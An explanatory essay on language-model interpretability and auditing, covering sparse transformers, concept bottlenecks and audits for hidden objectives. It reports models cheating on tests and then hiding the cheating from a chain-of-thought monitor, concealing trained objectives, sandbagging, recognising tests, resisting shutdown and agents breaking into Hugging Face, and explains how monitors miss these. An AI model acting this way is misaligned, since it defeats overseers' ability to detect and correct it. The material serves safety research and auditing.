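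Gao and colleagues looked for circuits using 20 simple tasks they wrote, in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. They gave every node an on/off switch. A node is a neuron, or a single number that a layer reads or writes, and switching it off fixes it at its average value. Gradient descent adjusted the switches to reduce both the loss on the task and the number of nodes left on. The target was a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

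Circuits in the sparse models had about 16 times fewer connections than circuits in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections and works like this:

1. One neuron in the first layer becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.
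3. A positive value favours a double mark, and a negative value favours a single one.

This circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections between its main parts and the rest of the network. Some of its nodes also respond to other things in the training data, so even in this circuit a part can have more than one function.

The researchers used a second circuit to predict the model's mistakes. This circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Suppose an average above 0.1 means two brackets. A nested list with 2 open brackets among 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model closes it correctly. With 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model writes one bracket too few. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the whole model fails on long lists in this way, as do dense models of similar ability. The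 researchers could also make the model write one bracket too many by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list.

The researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, and had chosen those three because they looked simple. For the bracket circuit, they removed some redundant parts and rescaled others to compensate. The automatic method also adjusts the scale and offset of the final logits after pruning, and the researchers say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

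The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, making a model sparser simplifies its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making it wider without adding nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

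They therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They took an existing dense model and trained a new sparse model, along with translators that convert between the two models' internal values at each layer. When they reversed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated this change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. These results are encouraging, but two small examples are not enough to tell whether the translation would work for complex behaviour.

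### Can people describe a single weight?

A small circuit explains one task, but the same weight may also matter in other tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore tested single weights on every kind of text the model was trained on. They set a weight to zero, found the places where the predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a rule describing those places. For example, one weight mattered near words such as "called" and "shouted".

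Each rule was tested by restoring the removed weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves 0.002 of that increase, the rule recovers 80%. If restoring it everywhere else leaves 0.009, that recovers only 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.75. A rule also fails if it applies to more than half of all positions, because a rule that applied everywhere would recover the whole increase without explaining anything.

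The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | On the text used to write the rule | Reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The best comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and learned from the same simple stories. Sparsity made weights about six times as likely to have a reliable description. But at least 85% of the nonzero weights in both sparse models had no reliable description, and a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does. The Pythia results also show that a description can easily fit by chance if nobody tests it on new text.

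### Readable steps inside a model

Developers can also leave most of a network unrestricted but make its calculation pass through a few readable steps. In a *concept bottleneck model*, one part of the network predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape. Another part uses only these predictions to name the species. A person who sees that the network has got the beak shape wrong can correct it, and the network then recalculates the answer.

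In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) proposes extending this idea to language models. A model would have *generative interpretability* if its calculation passed through several checkpoints whose meaning people can read, and if changing a checkpoint changed what followed. In Yang's example, a customer asks for a refund, and the amount appears as a separate value inside the model. The company can check and correct this value before the model acts, which an explanation reconstructed afterwards would not allow.

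Yang does not ask for every part to be readable, because the network would then lose superposition. In the earlier pentagon example, two neurons stored five features, but they could store only two if each feature needed its own neuron. The loss would be far greater in a large network.

The paper reports no experiments, and the largest obstacle to its proposal is the vocabulary. People can list the fields of a refund request, but a general-purpose model would need checkpoints for almost any subject. Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write down general knowledge by hand, never came close to covering what a language model covers. Yang hopes to merge and extend existing collections of symbols automatically.

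A readable step can also carry information that its label doesn't describe, a problem known as *leakage*. Suppose a network scores "yellow wings" as 0.91 for every goldfinch and 0.92 for every canary. A person reads both scores as "yes", but the next part of the network can use the last digit to tell the species apart. Training both parts together rewards this, much as CycleGAN's training rewarded hiding a photograph in a map.

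One test is to round the scores to 0 or 1 and see whether accuracy falls. Another is to check whether the scores predict something they should not. In 2021 Anita Mahinpei and colleagues examined a network whose only concepts were "this digit is a 4" and "this digit is a 5". For any other digit, both answers should be no, yet the exact scores helped predict whether the digit was odd or even.

Yang's definition allows the refund to depend on the amount shown at the checkpoint and also on information hidden in its format, or on another path through the network. Someone who relies on a checkpoint would need to test for both.

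### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should not use an opaque model for high-stakes decisions when a readable one would do. Yang cites her as the advocate of fully readable models. Rudin objected to the alternative of explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler one. If the simpler model agrees with the original in 90% of cases, its explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and a simpler model that always agreed would make the original unnecessary.

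Rudin also disputes that making a model readable usually makes it less accurate, at least for tabular data whose columns already have clear meanings. When many models fit such data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. A good score does not determine how a model works inside, which allows strange solutions but can also allow clear ones.

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A list of three rules based on age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as accurately. But both were right only about two-thirds of the time, so the example may mainly show that arrests are hard to predict.

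A 2015 medical comparison by Rich Caruana and colleagues is more convincing. They predicted which pneumonia patients would die, using a model that adds up a separate curve for each factor and a few for pairs of factors. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees and is hard to read. The curves also showed that asthma seemed to lower the risk of death. Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did better. A system that used this pattern to decide who needed care might have sent these patients home. Doctors could see the curve and correct it, whereas a random forest could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

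Restrictions reduce accuracy more when the input is raw pixels or text. In the 2020 paper by Pang Wei Koh and colleagues that introduced concept bottlenecks, an ordinary network identified about 82% of birds correctly. A bottleneck model with both parts trained together reached about 80%, and one whose second part had learned from people's concept labels reached about 76%. Less can leak in the second model, so leakage may explain some of the difference between the two bottleneck models. But on knee X-rays, the bottleneck models estimated the severity of arthritis slightly better than the ordinary network did.

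The evolved robot controller and the sparse transformers also support the view that restrictions can exclude useful solutions. *Explorations in design space* (Thompson, 1999) argues that conventional electronic design never considers most possible circuits, and that evolution can reach some of those it misses. The paper treats the claim that these circuits are better in practice as a working hypothesis. Some opaque parts are also unnecessary. GPT-2 models lost little accuracy without layer normalisation, and gated attention improved predictions while nearly eliminating attention sinks.

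Anyone who wants to use an opaque model for predictions from tables of data should have to justify it, since trying a readable one takes little effort. But nobody has built a readable model that can do what a large language model does.

### Training a system to look understandable

Developers might try to avoid this choice by adding a measure of readability to the loss:

total loss = task loss + *λ* × unreadability

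The constant *λ* sets how much readability counts. Training lowers only the measured unreadability, so the calculation can move to a part of the system that the measure does not cover.

The two-weight network from the beginning shows how. Suppose that *a* and *b* now multiply two copies of a signal the network should not use, such as a sign that an X-ray came from a portable machine. An inspection tool can see only the first copy, and the developers penalise what it finds:

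total loss = (*a* + *b* − 3)² + *a*²

Training from zero led to *a* = *b* = 1.5 without the penalty, but adding the penalty changes the result to *a* = 0 and *b* = 3. The tool no longer detects the signal, but the network's output depends on it exactly as much as before.

Something similar may have happened in a real language model. In 2022 Elhage's group tried to give more neurons a single clear meaning by replacing the usual activation function with one that multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax share. This preserves a strong signal in one neuron and weakens signals spread over several. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (1, 1, −1, −1) shrinks to about (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06). The model predicted text less well until the researchers added layer normalisation after this step, which turns the second result back into (1, 1, −1, −1). More neurons in the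 new model did have clear meanings, but the researchers suspected that other features had only become smaller in the neuron values that people inspected, and that the normalisation then restored them.

OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a model in training had learned to pass programming tests by cheating, and that it often wrote about this openly in its chain of thought. A second model could catch the cheating by reading that text. When the researchers penalised the reasoning that the second model flagged, cheating fell at first. With more training, the model stopped mentioning its cheating but still did much of it, so the second model could no longer catch it from the text.

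A hard limit on the number of nonzero weights is safer than this kind of penalty, because a weight of zero cannot carry a hidden calculation. The sparse models also did well on tests not used in their training. Ablating the small circuits badly damaged performance on the tasks, and the rules for single weights held on new text far more often than in dense models. This is good evidence that sparsity makes a network easier to understand rather than just improving one measure.

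Even the nonzero weights can be hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several nodes, and some nodes carry information in how active they are, as the bracket counter does. The researchers also compared many training settings by the size of the resulting circuits, so their choices partly optimized circuit size even though gradient descent did not. Drori's sparse model has a dense output layer, which improves its predictions, but sparsity does not make that layer readable.

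Developers can reduce the risk by keeping at least one test of readability out of training. That test loses some of its value each time they use it to decide which model to keep, because choosing between models is also a form of optimisation.

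## What an audit of a model can establish

Relying on a large language model means trusting a partly opaque system, and philosophers and AI researchers disagree about when that is reasonable. Since 2025, researchers have tested auditors by hiding something in a model and checking which auditors find it.

### Trusting a tested record

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they still do not fully know why lithium steadies people's moods. They prescribe both because the drugs have done well in tests and in use. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine should treat AI systems the same way and care more about whether a system is accurate than whether anyone can explain it.

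London also warns that plausible explanations can mislead, and a drug trial provides an example. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their heartbeat is irregular, so in the 1980s many doctors gave them drugs that suppress irregular beats. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but when researchers tested two of these drugs against a placebo, 7.7% of the patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.0% of those on the placebo.

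Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend a more general version of this view, which they call *computational reliabilism*, in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They argue that people are justified in believing a computer's result if the process behind it gives correct results most of the time. People can find evidence of this without following the calculation itself, by checking the program against its mathematical model and against the world, varying the assumptions to see whether the result holds, looking at the history of similar programs, and drawing on expert knowledge.

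Deciding which record counts is difficult. The imaginary network that recognised portable X-ray machines had a perfect record, but only at its first hospital. London would restrict each system to the task and setting in which it has been tested. That is a good answer for a program that reads X-rays, but developers sell language models because people can use them for tasks that nobody tested. Durán and Formanek can reply that their evidence includes expert knowledge, and that a radiologist would have asked about the portable machines. However, they developed their account for scientific simulations, whose programmers usually start from known equations. Nobody has equations for good advice to check a language model against.

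### Knowing the mechanism

Kathleen Creel argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) that treating an opaque system as a mere instrument makes it harder to notice when a result comes from the instrument and not from the world. Creel distinguishes three things one can know about a program: the algorithm it follows, how the code implements that algorithm, and what happened when the code ran on particular hardware and data. Someone could know the first two about Foerster's digit network and still miss that it worked by rounding small numbers to zero.

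Creel asks only for the kind of transparency that a given task needs, and accepts that complete transparency is often impossible. This answers the objection that nobody can fully understand a system with billions of weights. For example, a doctor who moves a system to another hospital needs to know which signals it uses, but not how each neuron computes them.

Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, a language model may recognise that it is being tested. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that training could produce models that deceive people, and that such models would be hard to detect from their behaviour. He hopes developers will be able to scan a model much as doctors scan a patient, correct any problem with further training, and then scan it again. The essay set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems with such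 scans by 2027.

### Internal evidence as one layer among several

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that any such scan will be reliable enough. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) gives reasons described in earlier sections, including superposition, what sparse autoencoders leave unexplained, and parts that compensate for one another. Nanda also thinks behavioural tests are unreliable, so he wants developers to use both scans and behavioural tests. A weaker version of Amodei's case still holds, because a scan that misses many problems is worth having if it finds some that the other tests miss.

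How much a second check helps depends on whether it misses the same problems as the first. If two checks each miss 20% of problems and their failures are unrelated, 4% of problems get past both, but if they miss the same problems, 20% do. Internal and behavioural checks plausibly tend to fail for different reasons, since a model that acts well during a test may still contain a readable sign that it has recognised the test. However, nobody has measured how often the two kinds of check miss the same problems in models that deceive of their own accord.

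In December 2025 Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would no longer aim mainly to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would choose problems on which it could measure progress, and try the simplest method first. Earlier that year, for example, two of its members had examined reports that models resist being shut down. Without examining individual neurons, they read the model's chain of thought and edited its instructions. They found that the model complied once they stated clearly in the instructions that shutdown took priority over finishing the task.

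Critics can object that only a fairly complete understanding of a model could support a strong guarantee, so a team that stops pursuing that understanding gives up the main goal. The team answers that years of ambitious work have not come close to such a guarantee, while partial methods are already useful. It does not ask others to stop more ambitious research, such as OpenAI's work on sparse transformers.

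### Hiding an objective for auditors to find

Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, ran a blind test of auditors in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first made a model with an aim that they knew and the auditors did not:

1. They trained a version of Claude on invented documents about *reward models*, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The documents described 52 odd preferences of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in every recipe.
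2. They trained the model to satisfy many of these preferences. It then also satisfied some that this training had left out, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.
3. They trained it not to admit the aim when asked.

Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They searched the training data, studied the model's behaviour and examined its internal vectors with sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, and it failed. The game is good evidence that generous access helps auditors, but weak evidence for internal methods in particular, because every team with the weights also had the training data and only one team had neither.

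Anthropic later gave the same model to AI agents acting as auditors. A single agent found the objective in 13% of its attempts, and the rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations. One unsuccessful audit of this kind would therefore provide very little evidence that a model has no such objective.

*AuditBench* (2026) allows a better comparison of methods. It contains 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion. For each behaviour, some models learned it from example conversations and others from documents describing it. Further training taught the models not to disclose it. An AI agent investigates each model with one extra tool at a time, and the benchmark records how often the agent correctly identifies the behaviour.

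The best tools had other language models write a wide variety of prompts for the model under investigation, and used no internal evidence. Tools that read or changed the model's internal vectors did worse, although they sometimes improved on the agent's basic equipment. On one group of models trained on documents, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% with the five internal tools. On models trained on example conversations, it stayed about the same. The *activation oracle*, one of the two strongest internal tools, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal vectors. It beat the basic equipment on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

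Part of the explanation is that a tool can produce a useful clue that the agent doesn't use. The choice of behaviours also matters, because flattery and self-promotion show up in ordinary answers, which favours anyone who collects many answers. If a behaviour depended on a rare trigger, the prompts might never include that trigger, and internal tools might do better by comparison.

More generally, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can vary a lot with how researchers do the narrow extra training that implants these behaviours. It is also unclear whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviours helps with those that arise naturally. The paper therefore applies the same kind of measurement to explanations of ordinary behaviour. An agent predicts what a model will do, and a tool counts as helpful only if the agent predicts better with it than without it.

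A model can also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones did. Behavioural methods failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer consistently restored its full ability, but the same training also improved some honest models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

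### Internal evidence in developers' own reports

Developers publish a document called a *system card* with each major model, and some system cards now include evidence from inside the model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers looked for internal directions connected with recognising that a situation was artificial. They suppressed the directions they found and reran some of the safety tests. Certain kinds of bad behaviour became more common, so part of the model's good conduct had depended on recognising the tests. The researchers needed only a way to weaken this recognition, not a full account of how it works. Any directions they failed to find would have remained active.

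Much of the evidence in these documents is still behavioural. To check whether Claude Opus 4.6 was sandbagging, Anthropic had a model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic thought it unlikely that Opus 4.6 would hold back without mentioning this in its reasoning. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, doubts that developers can rely on that assumption for much longer.

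Anthropic also looked for hidden messages in the model's reasoning by training on paraphrased versions of it. Performance did not suffer, so any hidden messages that the paraphrasing destroyed had not been important for the training. However, thezvi notes that the test used problems from a mathematics competition, where a model has no incentive to hide anything. The result is evidence that the model does not need hidden messages to do mathematics, but much weaker evidence about what it would do if it had such an incentive.

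### METR's review of a low-risk conclusion

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report which concluded that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed that part of the report in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. METR did not have much confidence in the models' training or the safeguards around them. It thought the evidence was far too weak to rule out misalignment, and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

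A reviewer can agree with a conclusion without accepting the argument for it, and METR has made this distinction before. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusions about the risks of automated research.

An auditor can argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause harm, without knowing what the model is aiming at or how its parts work. But this argument weakens as models become more capable, and it relies on measurements of ability that a model could distort by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

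METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did, so someone who read only the public report would have been too confident in that monitoring.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now work inside Anthropic with company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk staff. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can dispute these redactions publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less access, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

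Even METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, although it generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. Withholding the architecture matters little for tests of behaviour but more for studies of a model's internals. Entropy neurons and attention sinks both depend on architectural details, so an inspector who doesn't know those details may look in the wrong place.

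OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026. The agreements that OpenAI announced in November are narrower:

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | A main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI approves in advance which employees it may talk to freely |
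| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The insides of models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms of the arrangement at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

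Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an unpaid six-week visit that will begin in early December. Transluce will read raw chains of thought and many transcripts, and it will publish a list of its access requests and whether OpenAI agreed to them. It will give its full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public version can cover only released models, so readers will learn nothing directly about the newest ones.

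Critics object mainly to the limits on what the evaluators can see and check. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages, and says conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. thezvi adds that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI answers that no standards for such arrangements exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

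Time also limits what an audit can establish. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate OpenAI after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. They had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. An audit done this way depends on another opaque system, and the auditors have to estimate that system's errors too.

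Terms like these affect what a reader can conclude when no bad news is published. If an evaluator needs the developer's permission to publish, the developer may simply have withheld it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, addresses this by stating that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

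### When an auditor finds a harmful mechanism

If adding a direction to the residual stream makes a model lie, this shows that the model can lie under that intervention, but not that it ever lies without it, because changing activations can open routes that the network does not normally use. An automated search can also flag directions by chance. If it tests 100,000 directions and wrongly flags one in a thousand, it will produce about 100 false alarms.

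The auditor would have a much stronger finding if they found an ordinary input on which the direction becomes active and the model lies, and then showed that the model tells the truth when they suppress the direction. Other people could then run the same input and see the lie for themselves, even if they disagree about what the direction represents. Marks's teams could check their suspicions in the same way, by asking the model for recipes and looking for chocolate in them.

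Unintended components give little reason to doubt a confirmed finding of harmful behaviour, but more reason to doubt a developer's claim to have removed it. A mechanism for lying might have backups, as the name movers in GPT-2 Small do. After a repair, the auditor therefore has to search for the behaviour again, on inputs that nobody used to make the repair.

### When an auditor finds nothing

A search that finds nothing is only as informative as the search was likely to succeed. Let *p* be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a certain hidden behaviour, and *d* the probability that the audit would detect it. If there are no false alarms, the probability after a clean result is

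*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

If *p* is 10% and *d* is 46.9%, the internal tools' average on one group of *AuditBench* models, a clean audit lowers the probability from 10% to about 5.6%. If *d* were 90%, the probability would fall to about 1.1%. A second clean audit with the lower detection rate would reduce 5.6% to about 3%, but only if the two audits miss the behaviour for unrelated reasons, and repeating a method that cannot detect the behaviour would not reduce it at all.

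Unintended components weaken this inference more than they weaken any other. They add places where a search can miss a behaviour, and they make *d* hard to estimate, because researchers can measure detection rates only on behaviours they know about. A tool that finds 9 out of 10 implanted behaviours may find a much smaller share of those that arose in ordinary training through a route the tool does not cover. An auditor can still defend a narrower claim, for example that a given search would probably have found any flattery of the kind in the benchmark.

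### When a part has no known role

Nearly all the parts of a large model are unexplained, as are most of the weights even in sparse transformers, so an unexplained part is not a warning in itself. But it isn't safe to ignore or delete such a part, because it may turn out to matter, as entropy neurons did.

If parts of a model remain unexplained, an auditor cannot conclude that the model is safe just because its known mechanisms are. The auditor would also have to show that the unexplained parts contribute little, for example by ablating them all together and counting how many answers change. If very few change, the known parts explain most of the model's behaviour on the inputs tested, though perhaps not on rare ones.

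Other arguments don't require an account of every part, such as Thompson and Layzell's argument about the resetting loops. For a language model, a comparable argument is usually about something outside the network. A model with no connection to the internet cannot attack a website, whatever its neurons are doing. The auditor then has to examine the barrier between the model and the internet instead of the neurons, and that barrier may also be faulty. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

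### When a model behaves well on tests

If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, provided that the tests are a random sample of the situations it will meet and that it behaves the same way in testing and in use. The calculation is valid however strange the model's components are. This is the core of London's position. Unintended components do not refute it, but they make it harder to know whether the two conditions hold.

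OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports specify which claim the set-up was designed to test, which helps with the first condition. A reader can then see, for instance, that a test of short conversations provides little evidence about an agent that works for hours with other programs.

The second condition is more troublesome. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. More realistic tests should help, but people judge realism by what they can notice. Networks can classify images by patterns that people cannot see, so a test that looks natural to its author might still contain a pattern that reveals it as a test.

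If a model can recognize a test, auditors can suppress the internal signs of that recognition, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. They can also study records of real work. Apollo, for example, asks whether models have tried to subvert their developers' controls during use inside OpenAI. Such records avoid the problem of artificial tests, although a model may still behave differently because it expects someone to read them.

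Poor results on tests of dangerous abilities need similar care, because they support the kind of argument METR mainly relied on. A model might have failed deliberately, so the auditor can train it briefly on correct answers and test it again. This kind of training restored the hidden abilities in the sandbagging game. If the model still fails, that is fairly good evidence that it lacks the ability, and the auditor can get this evidence without knowing what any of the model's neurons do. The evidence applies only to that model, so the developer's next one needs new tests.
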